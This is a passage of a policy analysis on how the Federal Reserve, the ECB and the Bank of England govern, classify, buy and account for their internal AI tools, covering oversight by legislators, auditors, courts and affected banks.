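The chief AI officer must explicitly approve any high-impact use. Staff must test the tool beforehand and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review that assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After release, the agency must monitor the tool, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, let people affected by its decisions appeal. If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop using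 the tool.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but only if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably hold up critical operations. In a market panic, for example, a month of testing might make a monitoring tool useless. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

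The Board also has technical controls that display warnings about forbidden uses, look for unusual activity and can shut down AI that breaks the policy. Staff who misuse AI may lose access to the Board's computers and face discipline. These controls can stop an economist from using a forbidden chatbot, but preventing bad forecasts from an approved model is the job of validators and the unit that uses the model.

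The Board's programme separates duties less than the three lines of defence do, because the same team administers the policy, approves uses and includes the programme's risk managers. Vought requires chief AI officers to promote AI as well as oversee it, and an official whose success depends on wider use has a reason to approve doubtful tools. The independent reviewer offsets this conflict, but agencies must appoint one only for high-impact AI.

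The Federal Reserve Board's inspector general, an independent office that audits the Board, is the closest thing it has to a third line. The OIG's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) lists making good use of AI as one of those challenges. This suggests the auditors see a risk in using too little AI as well as in using it badly.

The Board is developing a framework that matches the level of approval to the level of risk, so lower-level officials may soon be able to approve more uses. Vought encourages agencies to let the officials who are responsible for a task's results accept the risk of using AI for it. Those officials know the work best and will have to deal with any mistakes. They are also often the ones who asked for the tool.

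### Should any of the 38 uses count as high-impact?

The Federal Reserve Board lists 38 individual uses of AI in its 2025 inventory. Sixteen were deployed, seven were pilots, and the Board was developing or acquiring the other 15. It classified none of them as high-impact. The column for explaining why a use is not high-impact contains "n/a" in every row.

The hardest case to classify is the model that sorts community banks into risk tiers and helps determine how intensively supervisors examine each bank. It is in regular use, so it passes the first step of the Board's test. Bank supervision is not among the 15 presumed purposes, so its classification depends on the definition.

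The wording mostly favours the Board. The definition covers effects on six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure and public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive government information

A lighter or heavier examination does not obviously affect any of these. Vought also notes that AI used in a decision in one of the presumed categories may not be high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for that decision. Supervisors know more about a bank than its tier, so the tier may not be a principal basis for theirs. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise describes the category in terms of individuals' rights, opportunities, access to services and safety,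 which have little to do with planning a bank examination.

The text also supports the case against the Board's classification. The definition refers to "a" principal basis, so the tier could qualify even if supervisors also use other information. In several places the definition covers effects on an "entity", and a bank is an entity. A use is not exempt because a human makes the decision. The list of presumed purposes is not exhaustive. No system is too simple to count as AI, so the Board could not rely on the model being an ordinary formula.

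The most promising argument rests on critical infrastructure, a category in which the US government includes financial services. The model sorts many community banks, and a flaw in it could hide the same weakness in dozens of them at once. The failure of just one would hardly threaten the financial system.

Vought also describes the risks of AI more broadly, including decisions that nobody notices because the AI "silently declines to take an action". A weak bank left in the low-risk tier fits this description well. But the description is only guidance on how AI can cause harm and does not change the definition of high-impact AI.

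On balance, the Board's classification is defensible. The Board also had no duty to explain it, because Vought requires a written explanation only when an agency decides that a use in one of the categories presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. The problem is that the rules mainly protect people who know that a government decision has harmed them. A weak bank that gets a light examination has no reason to complain, so a right to appeal would not help. If the bank later fails, the losses fall on others, such as uninsured depositors and the deposit insurance fund.

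Some of the other requirements would help, especially having someone independent review the assessment and a named official sign to accept the risk. The Board can apply both to this model without changing its label. It may already do something similar, since its plan includes model validation and code review before a pilot goes into regular use.

Vought exempts pilots of high-impact AI from the minimum requirements if they are limited in scale and duration. The Board's other risk model for banks has been a pilot for more than six years. The Board does not need the exemption for it, because it does not consider the model high-impact, but the pilot's length is a reason to be wary of any rule that treats pilots as temporary.

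The inventory has a separate list for common uses such as first drafts, summaries and code, where agencies do not have to report each project. This public list treats a chatbot that drafts a seminar invitation and one that drafts a warning to a bank as the same use, although the Board's policy may separate them internally.

### A new name in October 2026

Anderson Monken leads the Federal Reserve's AI programme, with the title of Chief Super Intelligence Officer. Executive Order 14434 announced the "Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, and a month later the Federal Reserve changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" on its pages where it thought this appropriate.

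In its explanation, the Board mentions only the change of terms. The Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, dated 30 October 2026, still responds to M-25-21, so the legal basis of the high-impact test has not changed. The new name does not indicate to the public how advanced a tool is, since one of the Board's pilots, a decision tree that looks for outliers in deposit data, would count as super intelligence.

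### How the ECB and the Bank of England differ

The ECB also uses three lines for its risks in general: managers' own controls, then risk and compliance functions, then internal audit. It is an EU institution, so the EU's AI Act applies to its use of AI. The act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and evaluating job applicants. Like the American list, it does not include ranking banks for supervision.

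Heimdall, the ECB tool that reads questionnaires about people banks want on their boards, is harder to classify under the act. These people are candidates for a job, but the bank chooses them and the ECB only judges whether they are suitable. The act makes an exception for some tools that only prepare an assessment, and the ECB's Pedro Machado has described Heimdall in similar terms. Its legal status could therefore depend on whether supervisors make their own assessment or mostly accept what the tool highlights.

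The Bank of England has chosen to apply the principles of the Senior Managers Regime, which it enforces at commercial banks, to its own leaders. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. This makes responsibility clearer than assigning it to a committee, because it names one person. The statements can still leave gaps. If a model ranks banks badly, the head of supervision could blame the data department that built it, and the head of data could reply that supervisors chose to rely on it. A central bank should state in writing who is responsible for the model before releasing it. Under the three lines of defence, the owner would be the head of supervision.

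### Confidential data in bought tools

The Board's staff built 21 of the 23 individual tools that were in use or being piloted. The Board bought the other two, which are the only ones the inventory classifies as generative AI: an assistant that answers questions about staff benefits, and a system that transcribes and redacts video from the inspector general's body cameras. Most of the AI the Board buys consists of the chatbots and coding assistants on its list of common uses.

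A central bank's prompts can be very sensitive. A trader could profit greatly from seeing a draft interest-rate statement, and news that a bank's rating has fallen could start a run on it. The BIS warns that AI tools may store what users type, use it for further training and accidentally reveal it to other users. It recommends checking where the data go, including whether the supplier shares them with other companies, and rereading the supplier's terms periodically, because they can change without notice. Vought wants federal contracts to stop suppliers from training their commercial products on government data without express permission.

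Staff also need a rule that they can apply in seconds. Most central banks already classify documents by secrecy, so the simplest rule states the highest class that each tool may receive. The BIS also recommends classifying each model by the most sensitive data used to train it. A model trained on examination reports would then be as confidential as the reports. This is cautious but sensible, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

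Data kept inside a central bank is not automatically safe. American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* reports that the inspector general found the Federal Reserve Board's information security programme was no longer effective. The audit was not specific to AI, but a central bank that moves a model from a supplier's computers to its own will depend on this kind of programme. A large supplier may well have better security, though it is also a more attractive target.

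### Updates that undo earlier tests

A supplier can improve its model on average and still make it worse for a particular task. The BIS considers everyday use of bought tools generally less risky than new AI projects, partly because it regards existing models as stable and predictable. That view is too optimistic for a service that the supplier updates whenever it wants.

Suppose staff test a tool on 200 letters and it misreads eight, all of them scanned. The manager approves it and tells staff to read scanned letters themselves. The supplier then updates the model. The new version also misreads eight of the 200, but these are all letters with large tables. The error rate is still 4%, so a dashboard would show no change. Staff are still reading the scanned letters, which the tool now reads correctly, but nobody is checking the letters with large tables.

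Vought defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters an AI's effects enough to make earlier tests, training or documentation misleading. A high-impact system needs a new assessment after such a change. The term also covers changes in how people use a tool, so it would apply to the audit-report tool that gradually replaced the people who read the reports.

The contract should require the supplier to tell the bank when it updates the tool and to keep the old version available for a few months. The first line can then run both versions on the same letters and look at every answer that differs, and the second line can decide whether the old approval is still valid. If the supplier will not agree to this, the manager has to rerun the tests regularly and accept that the tool may have changed between runs.

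Updates can also add AI to software that a central bank already owns. Vought's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors, which spares agencies a lot of pointless paperwork. But an update could give a word processor a button that sends a confidential draft to an outside model, without anyone proposing a new AI use. The security staff who approve software updates therefore need to check for new AI features, even if they have no other role in the AI programme.

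### When many depend on one supplier

In the Cambridge survey of 2026, 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI. Among central banks and other authorities, 48% did, or about 63% of those that used any foundation model. Some also use other suppliers, so these figures do not show how many would struggle if OpenAI's service stopped.

The BIS points out that a customer with few alternatives has little bargaining power. A small central bank that asks for a special clause on updates may be offered only the standard contract. It can change supplier more easily if it keeps its prompts, test documents and records of errors in its own systems, because it can then test a rival's model in days. If all of these are in the supplier's product, the bank will have to recreate them when it switches.

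Governments can also cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the episode. The 19-day interruption was long enough to cover the final preparations for an interest-rate decision or most of an on-site inspection.

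The usual protection against a supplier's failure is a second supplier. If two services each fail on four days a year for unrelated reasons, they will rarely fail on the same day. But a government order could apply to both at once. A central bank outside the United States that uses one American company as a backup for another is protected against a technical fault, but not against a decision by the US government. Using a supplier from a different country would reduce that risk but add the risk of a decision by another government.

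### Renting, running or sharing a model

A central bank can rent a model as an external service, run one itself, or share one with other central banks. To run its own, it can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that determine how the model works. The Board allows staff to use open-source models with acceptable licences and keeps a list of approved ones. It also authorises commercial tools for the most common low-risk uses.

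| | External service | Open-weight model run in-house | Shared central bank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts | The supplier, within the limits of the contract | The central bank | Whichever institution hosts the model |
| Who decides on updates | The supplier | The central bank | The institutions that share it |
| What could interrupt it | A technical failure, a business decision or a government order | A failure of the bank's own computers or the loss of key staff | A failure at the host or a dispute among the members |
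| Who maintains it | Mostly the supplier | The central bank | The host, with help from the others |

The external service is usually the easiest to start with and often the most capable. It suits work with public information, such as summarising published research. The central bank still has to test the results, even though it may have no access to the code or the training data. Vought's solution for US agencies is to question the service and study the answers, or to give the supplier test data and get the results back. Questioning the service directly gives better evidence, because a supplier that sees the test could tune its model to pass it.

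An open-weight model stays the same until the central bank changes it, so an approval continues to apply to the model in use. The supplier also cannot switch off a copy that the central bank has already downloaded. But the central bank has to do the supplier's work, which requires powerful computers and people who can secure the model and replace it when it becomes outdated. The BIS also recommends security checks on open-source models before use, because someone may have tampered with the training data. A small central bank might have only two people who can do all this, and both could leave in the same year.

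Central banks can spread the cost of AI by sharing it. The ECB and national supervisors already use common tools such as Athena, and the BIS has trained small language models on central bank texts. The Fed is sharing work among its regional banks. Christopher Waller, a member of the Board of Governors, discussed the Fed's internal use of AI in the speech *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller, 2026). PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Powers Internal Operations With New General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports Waller as saying that the Fed had built an "innovation practice" for the whole Federal Reserve System because testing and introducing technology together is more efficient than doing it at each bank.

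Testing a model jointly could save the twelve Reserve Banks a lot of staff time. If one test takes six people four months, twelve separate tests would take 288 months of staff time, while a joint test would take 24. Each bank would still have to check the model for its own purposes, but it could concentrate on what is different about its own use.

Shared models have two main disadvantages. A mistake in one reaches every member at the same time, and each may assume that another has tested for it. Secrecy laws may also prevent supervisors in one country from contributing their examination reports to a model that people in another country can use. Training a shared model only on public texts avoids this problem, but those texts contain less information about how banks get into trouble. The members also need to agree on who can withdraw the model, because a vote among 20 central banks would be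 slow when a fault is urgent.

A central bank can use all three, depending on how confidential the data are and how much harm an interruption would do. The supervisors with the audit-report tool might rent the best commercial model for published reports and use an open-weight one for confidential reports. If the rented service stopped, they could move its work to the open-weight model and accept weaker summaries for a few weeks. The manager should test the backup by switching off the main tool for a day every few months, because an untested backup may not work when needed.

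## How can outsiders hold a central bank to account for its AI?

The people who control AI inside a central bank all work for that bank, but legislators, auditors, judges, supervised banks and the public can demand explanations. These outsiders can find out a fair amount about AI in bank supervision, though often only after something has gone wrong, and very little about AI in monetary policy.

### The bargain behind independence

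Legislators give central banks control of interest rates partly because they might misuse that power themselves. A government has a reason to want cheap loans before an election, whatever happens to prices later. So legislators set a goal, let named officials pursue it without taking orders, and expect those officials to explain their decisions in public.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate a power only if they can state its goal clearly enough to check whether officials have met it. He also argues that legislators should keep the big choices about values and about who gains and who loses. The US Federal Reserve exercises powers that the Constitution gave to Congress, such as regulating the value of money. Levin and Skinner argue in *Central Bank Undersight* (2024) that Congress has a constitutional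 obligation to oversee how the Fed uses these powers.

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that AI complicates this relationship without formally changing it. Committee members may still cast every vote, but a system that influences which trends and risks they see also shapes their reasoning. Suppose a language model sorts 4,000 news reports and staff read the 20 it ranks highest. If a legislator later asks why the committee paid so little attention to falling rents, the reason may be that the reports on rents ranked 21st to 60th, even though nobody decided to ignore them. Formal responsibility is still clear, but it is hard to name the person whose judgement mattered.

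One reply is that legislators never followed the older economic models either. They asked whether inflation was at 2% and blamed the governor if it was not. A governor is responsible for relying on a bad model, whether it is a set of equations or a random forest.

The reply is right about blame but weaker on explanation. Few members of Congress could have checked FRB/US, the Fed's large model of the American economy. But the Fed publishes its code, so a university economist can rerun it and tell Congress about any errors. Nobody can rerun a rented language model after the supplier withdraws it. A random forest with published code and data would be about as easy to check as FRB/US, so Mustacchi's argument applies much more to some kinds of AI than to others.

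Mustacchi's argument also has to account for how little central banks recorded before AI. An economist who picked 20 newspaper articles by hand seldom wrote down why. A central bank that saves the model's instructions and full ranking would have better evidence of how the articles were chosen. AI therefore strains the bargain mainly where the central bank cannot reconstruct what the system contributed.

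### What legislators can ask

The Fed's chair reports to Congress on monetary policy twice a year, and its vice chair for supervision also testifies. The latest example is *Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026), given to a House committee on 1 December. The ECB's president answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament about four times a year, and members can also send written questions.

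Legislators can put an official's answers on record at a hearing, but the answers are useful only if the questions are specific. If a legislator asks "Is your AI safe?", the official will probably talk about responsible innovation in general terms. A more useful question is "How many of the banks that failed in the past five years did your model put in its lowest risk tier?", because the answer is a number. But legislators can ask this only if they know the model exists, and they have only a few minutes for questions.

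Some of the answers would involve confidential information about banks. In the EU, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board can discuss this information privately with the leaders of the parliamentary committee. That may satisfy those legislators, but voters have to trust their judgment.

### What auditors can open

The Congressional Research Service (2014) distinguishes disclosure, which is whatever the Federal Reserve releases, from oversight, which requires someone independent to evaluate it. For example, an auditor can read the files behind a published list.

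Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has wide access to the Fed's records. It can read samples of examination reports and the working papers behind them, and it can question contractors, which presumably includes AI suppliers. But the U.S. Code's *Title 31* bars it from auditing "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters", or staff communications about them. Applied to AI, the law seems to draw the line roughly here:

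| Use of AI at the Fed | Can the GAO audit it? |
|---|---|
| A model that ranks community banks by risk | Yes |
| The contract for a staff chatbot | Yes |
| A contractor's software that values collateral in an emergency lending programme | Yes, for purposes that Congress listed in 2010 |
| A machine learning forecast in a briefing for rate-setters | Probably not |
| A language model's summary of the rate-setters' debate | No |

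The Congressional Research Service explains that most economists think political independence leads to better policy, and that the Fed has opposed wider audits on those grounds. An audit in April of why March's forecast was gloomy could be used to put political pressure on the Fed. Reviewing the same forecasting model five years later, when the Fed publishes its briefing papers, would be much less risky. The ban on such audits has no time limit, so Congress would have to change the law to allow even a delayed review.

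In May 2025, the GAO reported on how seven financial regulators used AI. At the end of 2024, the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission had the most activities that used it. Officials from every regulator using AI said that it never made decisions by itself and was never the only source of information for a decision. This is only partly reassuring, because a model's output could determine nearly every decision without being the only source, as long as someone also briefly checked a bank's accounts. To review the regulators' own use of AI, the GAO relied on documents and interviews, and it reported no tests of how accurate their tools were.

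The Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has no remit over the Federal Open Market Committee. In April 2025, the OIG found that the Board had no formal overall plan for investing in AI, and advised the Board to develop its processes for validating models and reviewing code. None of the 15 current projects on the Board listed in the OIG's *Ongoing Work* is mainly about the Board's use of AI, and neither is any of the highlights in the OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September. One current project looks at which outside apps staff download to their work phones, so it could reveal unapproved chatbots.

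The inspector general's reviews of failed banks may reveal more. One current review covers Nano Banc, whose failure will cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $114 million. The reviewers will assess how the Board and the San Francisco Fed supervised the bank. They could ask which tier the Fed's risk model had given it, and whether a low tier had led to lighter examinations. This is the best chance to find a weak bank that the model missed, but one failure would be little evidence of the model's accuracy. To judge that, the reviewers would need the past tiers of all banks, including those that survived.

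The ECB's outside auditor, the European Court of Auditors, can examine how efficiently the ECB manages itself but not its choice of interest rates. In 2016 the auditors complained that the ECB had withheld documents they needed to assess its supervision of banks. The two institutions agreed on terms for access in 2019.

### How closely judges look

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons. The reasons must let the affected party understand the decision and let a court review it, but they need not describe every tool that staff used. If the ECB raises a bank's capital requirement and explains that the bank's property loans are weak, it has given a reason, even if a model first picked out those loans. If it wrote only that the bank had a high risk score, a court might well find the reasons inadequate.

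In *Gauweiler* (2015), a case about bond purchases, the EU Court of Justice accepted that the ECB has broad discretion in monetary policy. But the ECB must examine all the relevant elements carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons.

*ECB v Crédit Lyonnais* (2023) applied a similar approach to supervision. The bank wanted to leave certain state-backed claims out of its leverage calculation, and the ECB allowed only part of this. A lower court annulled the ECB's decision, but the Court of Justice overruled the lower court for replacing the ECB's assessment with its own. Judges can still check whether the ECB's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete. So if a model used the wrong figure for a bank's bad loans, a court could annul a decision that relied on the model's result. The court would probably not intervene if the figures were right and the bank objected only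 that the ECB gave the result too much weight.

Monetary policy seldom reaches a court, but a 2020 case shows why records matter. Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the side effects of its bond purchases against their benefits. The ECB then let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament, which accepted them as sufficient. If the ECB had used a language model for part of this assessment and nobody had kept the model's output, it might have had no documents to hand over.

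### What the public can read

The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each rate meeting and transcripts after about five years. The ECB publishes an account of each meeting after about four weeks but keeps the full minutes closed for 30 years. If a rate-setter questions an AI forecast in December 2026, the public could read the exact words from a Fed meeting in early 2032, but would have to wait until the end of 2056 for those from an ECB meeting. These records contain what people said at the meeting, so a model that nobody mentioned will not appear in them.

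For the Fed's other work, the public can consult its yearly inventory of AI uses. Agencies must describe how they manage risk only for uses they classify as high-impact. The Fed reported none, so it left that part of its 2025 inventory empty. How the Fed classifies its uses therefore determines how much the public learns as well as which controls apply. Anyone can comment on the inventory through a form on the Federal Reserve Board's website, but the Board has no published duty to reply.

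Journalists can also go to court. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act led to the release of records of the Fed's individual loans to banks. But the act exempts bank examination records, which would probably include a bank's risk tier.

### The EU's AI Act and privacy law at the ECB

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the EU's AI Act at the ECB. This independent authority has long enforced privacy law in about 80 EU institutions and agencies. While legislators were still amending the act, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, welcomed a clarification that the European Commission's AI Office would have no power over AI in EU institutions.

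The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) sets out the authority's new powers to demand documents, inspect premises without notice, order an institution to withdraw an AI system and impose fines. Under the EU AI Act, the fines can reach €1.5 million for forbidden uses and €750,000 for other breaches. The ECB could easily afford either fine, so an order to withdraw a system would hurt it more.

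In March 2026 the EDPS was still writing its procedures for complaints, fines and audits. It also expected difficulty with "hybrid" systems that involve both an EU institution and member states, for instance where the states supply the data and the institution runs the system. Supervisory tools that the ECB shares with national authorities could easily fall into this group, and it is not yet clear which regulator would oversee which part.

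Most of the act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have started. For the uses listed in the act, such as evaluating job applicants, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already in use may have longer. When the amendment was a proposal, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted that high-risk systems used by public authorities would still have until 2 August 2030. In the original act, that date applied to systems already in use when the main duties began. A recruitment tool that the ECB bought in 2025 might therefore not have to meet most of the duties until 2030, unless the ECB significantly changed its design.

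These dates hardly matter for a model that ranks banks, because the act does not list that use as high-risk. The act's right to an explanation covers only decisions based on listed systems, so a bank could not rely on that right.

Privacy law already applies, but it protects people, not companies. The ECB comes under Regulation 2018/1725, which is similar to the better-known General Data Protection Regulation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) told the European Parliament that its own privacy role covers AI in EU institutions even where the AI Act also applies. In November 2025, the EDPS issued guidance on managing AI risks. According to CADE's *The European Data Protection Supervisor issues guidance on managing AI risks*, the guidance covers a system from conception to retirement.

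A candidate for a bank's board could use this law. Heimdall, the ECB's tool for reading candidates' questionnaires, processes their personal data, which they can ask to see. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held, under the equivalent rule in the general law, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If supervisors almost always followed Heimdall's flags, the ECB could not be sure that having a person sign off on the decision would take it outside this rule. The comparison is loose, though, because Heimdall highlights passages and does not score the candidate.

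### A bank that a model ranks as risky

Suppose a model moves a bank from the low-risk tier to the high-risk one, though the bank's managers think nothing has changed. Examiners who used to stay for one week and read 60 loan files now stay for three weeks and ask for 200. The managers want to know why the model moved the bank, and to correct the ranking if it is wrong.

A Fed model might assign a community bank with $2 billion in assets to a tier. The bank's managers can learn from the public inventory that such a model exists, but not its variables, its cut-offs or any bank's tier. Their examiners may informally tell them more. But the tier would probably count as confidential supervisory information, which a bank may not publish or share with other banks. If 30 banks suspected that the model was unfair to farm lenders, they could not compare their tiers to find out.

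The bank almost certainly cannot appeal against the ranking. The Federal Reserve Board's *Internal Appeals Process for Material Supervisory Determinations* (2020) allows appeals only against written determinations, and an internal ranking that the Fed does not send to the bank would not qualify. A US court would probably not help either, because judges normally review only an agency's final actions, and sending more examiners is at most a step towards one.

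The managers can appeal the examiners' findings. If the longer visit ends with a written demand to fix the bank's lending, the appeal goes to three people who did not work on the case, usually from other Reserve Banks. They decide without deferring to the examiners, and they must meet the managers if asked. They must also identify precisely which information they relied on and provide it on request as far as the law allows. They generally do not release the examiners' working papers, where a risk tier would most likely appear. A second panel can then check whether the first panel's decision was reasonable.

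This fresh review protects the bank but does not correct the model. Suppose the model wrongly treated the one-off cost of closing a branch as a collapse in income. If the examiners find nothing wrong, the bank has lost two weeks and has nothing to appeal. If they find bad loans, the panel will judge the loans, regardless of why the Fed chose that bank. Either way, the model may make the same mistake next year.

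Banks may also be reluctant to appeal. The OCC noted that it received few appeals and, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, reasoned that banks may fear damaging their relationship with the regulator, or that informal talks may settle most disputes. The Fed's ombudsman handles complaints of retaliation. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has gone further by moving appeals to a standalone office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) calls this the most independent process of the three agencies.

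At the ECB, the equivalent case might involve a bank with €40 billion in assets. An ECB inspection on the bank's premises starts with a written decision that gives its subject and purpose. The bank's managers can challenge that decision, but it would be enough for it to give the purpose as "to assess credit risk", without mentioning a model. If the ECB only asks more questions from Frankfurt, it might not issue a decision.

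A bank gets stronger rights once the ECB plans a decision that would harm it, such as a higher capital requirement. The bank can see the file and comment before the ECB decides. But the ECB can withhold its internal documents and other banks' secrets, and a model's ranking of 100 banks may contain both. The bank might learn that it ranked 12th but be unable to check whether the banks ranked as safer really are safer.

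After the decision, the bank has one month to ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five outside experts, to check whether the ECB followed the law and its procedures. The ECB must consider the panel's opinion but need not follow it. The bank can also sue in the EU's General Court. The judges can examine how reliable the ranking is if the ECB's reasons rely on it, but the ranking will probably never come up if those reasons rely on what inspectors found in the loan files.

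Supervisors have a fair reason for secrecy, because banks that knew the cut-offs could exploit them. A sensible compromise would be to tell the bank which of its own figures had changed its tier. Its managers could then report a mistake, such as the branch closure, without learning how to exploit the model.

### The records that would answer the question

The Fed or the ECB could explain the ranking only if its own staff could still reconstruct it. Mustacchi suggests that when AI plays a material role, an institution should be able to trace what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limits they identified, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it. For the bank in the example, that would mean keeping the following:

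| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The bank's figures as they stood on the day | Did the model use a wrong or outdated number? |
| The exact version of the model and its cut-offs | Would the same figures produce the same tier again? |
| The tier, and the figures that changed it | Why did the bank move from low to high? |
| The reviewer's name, comments and any override | Did anyone question the result? |
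| The examination plan before and after staff saw the tier | Did the model make a difference? |
| The name of the official who approved the plan | Who has to explain it? |

The two versions of the plan are the easiest to forget. Without them, supervisors can truthfully say the tier was one of several considerations, but nobody can tell whether it added two weeks or no time at all.

Keeping these records is easy for a ranking model, which produces 2,800 sets a year if it ranks 700 banks every quarter. But if 3,000 staff each send a chatbot ten prompts a day for 220 days, they produce 6.6 million records a year, far more than anyone could review. A workable rule might be to keep the record whenever an AI output goes into a paper for decision-makers or changes what supervisors do. With a rented model, staff have to save the prompt, the documents and the full answer at the time, because they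 may not be able to run that version again. For the news reports on rents, this means saving the ranking of all 4,000, not just the top 20.

The records also have to be kept for years, because a bank may fail long after a light examination and the Fed publishes its transcripts only after five years. But a large archive of confidential prompts would be valuable to a spy or a trader, and the inspector general found in 2026 that the Board does not effectively manage the risk of insiders taking its information. Staff may also stop asking a model for arguments against the governor's view if they know every attempt stays on file. Both are reasons to keep what influenced the decision and delete the rest.

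A central bank could test its records by picking an old examination at random and asking an auditor who was not involved to explain, using only the files, why it took as long as it did.
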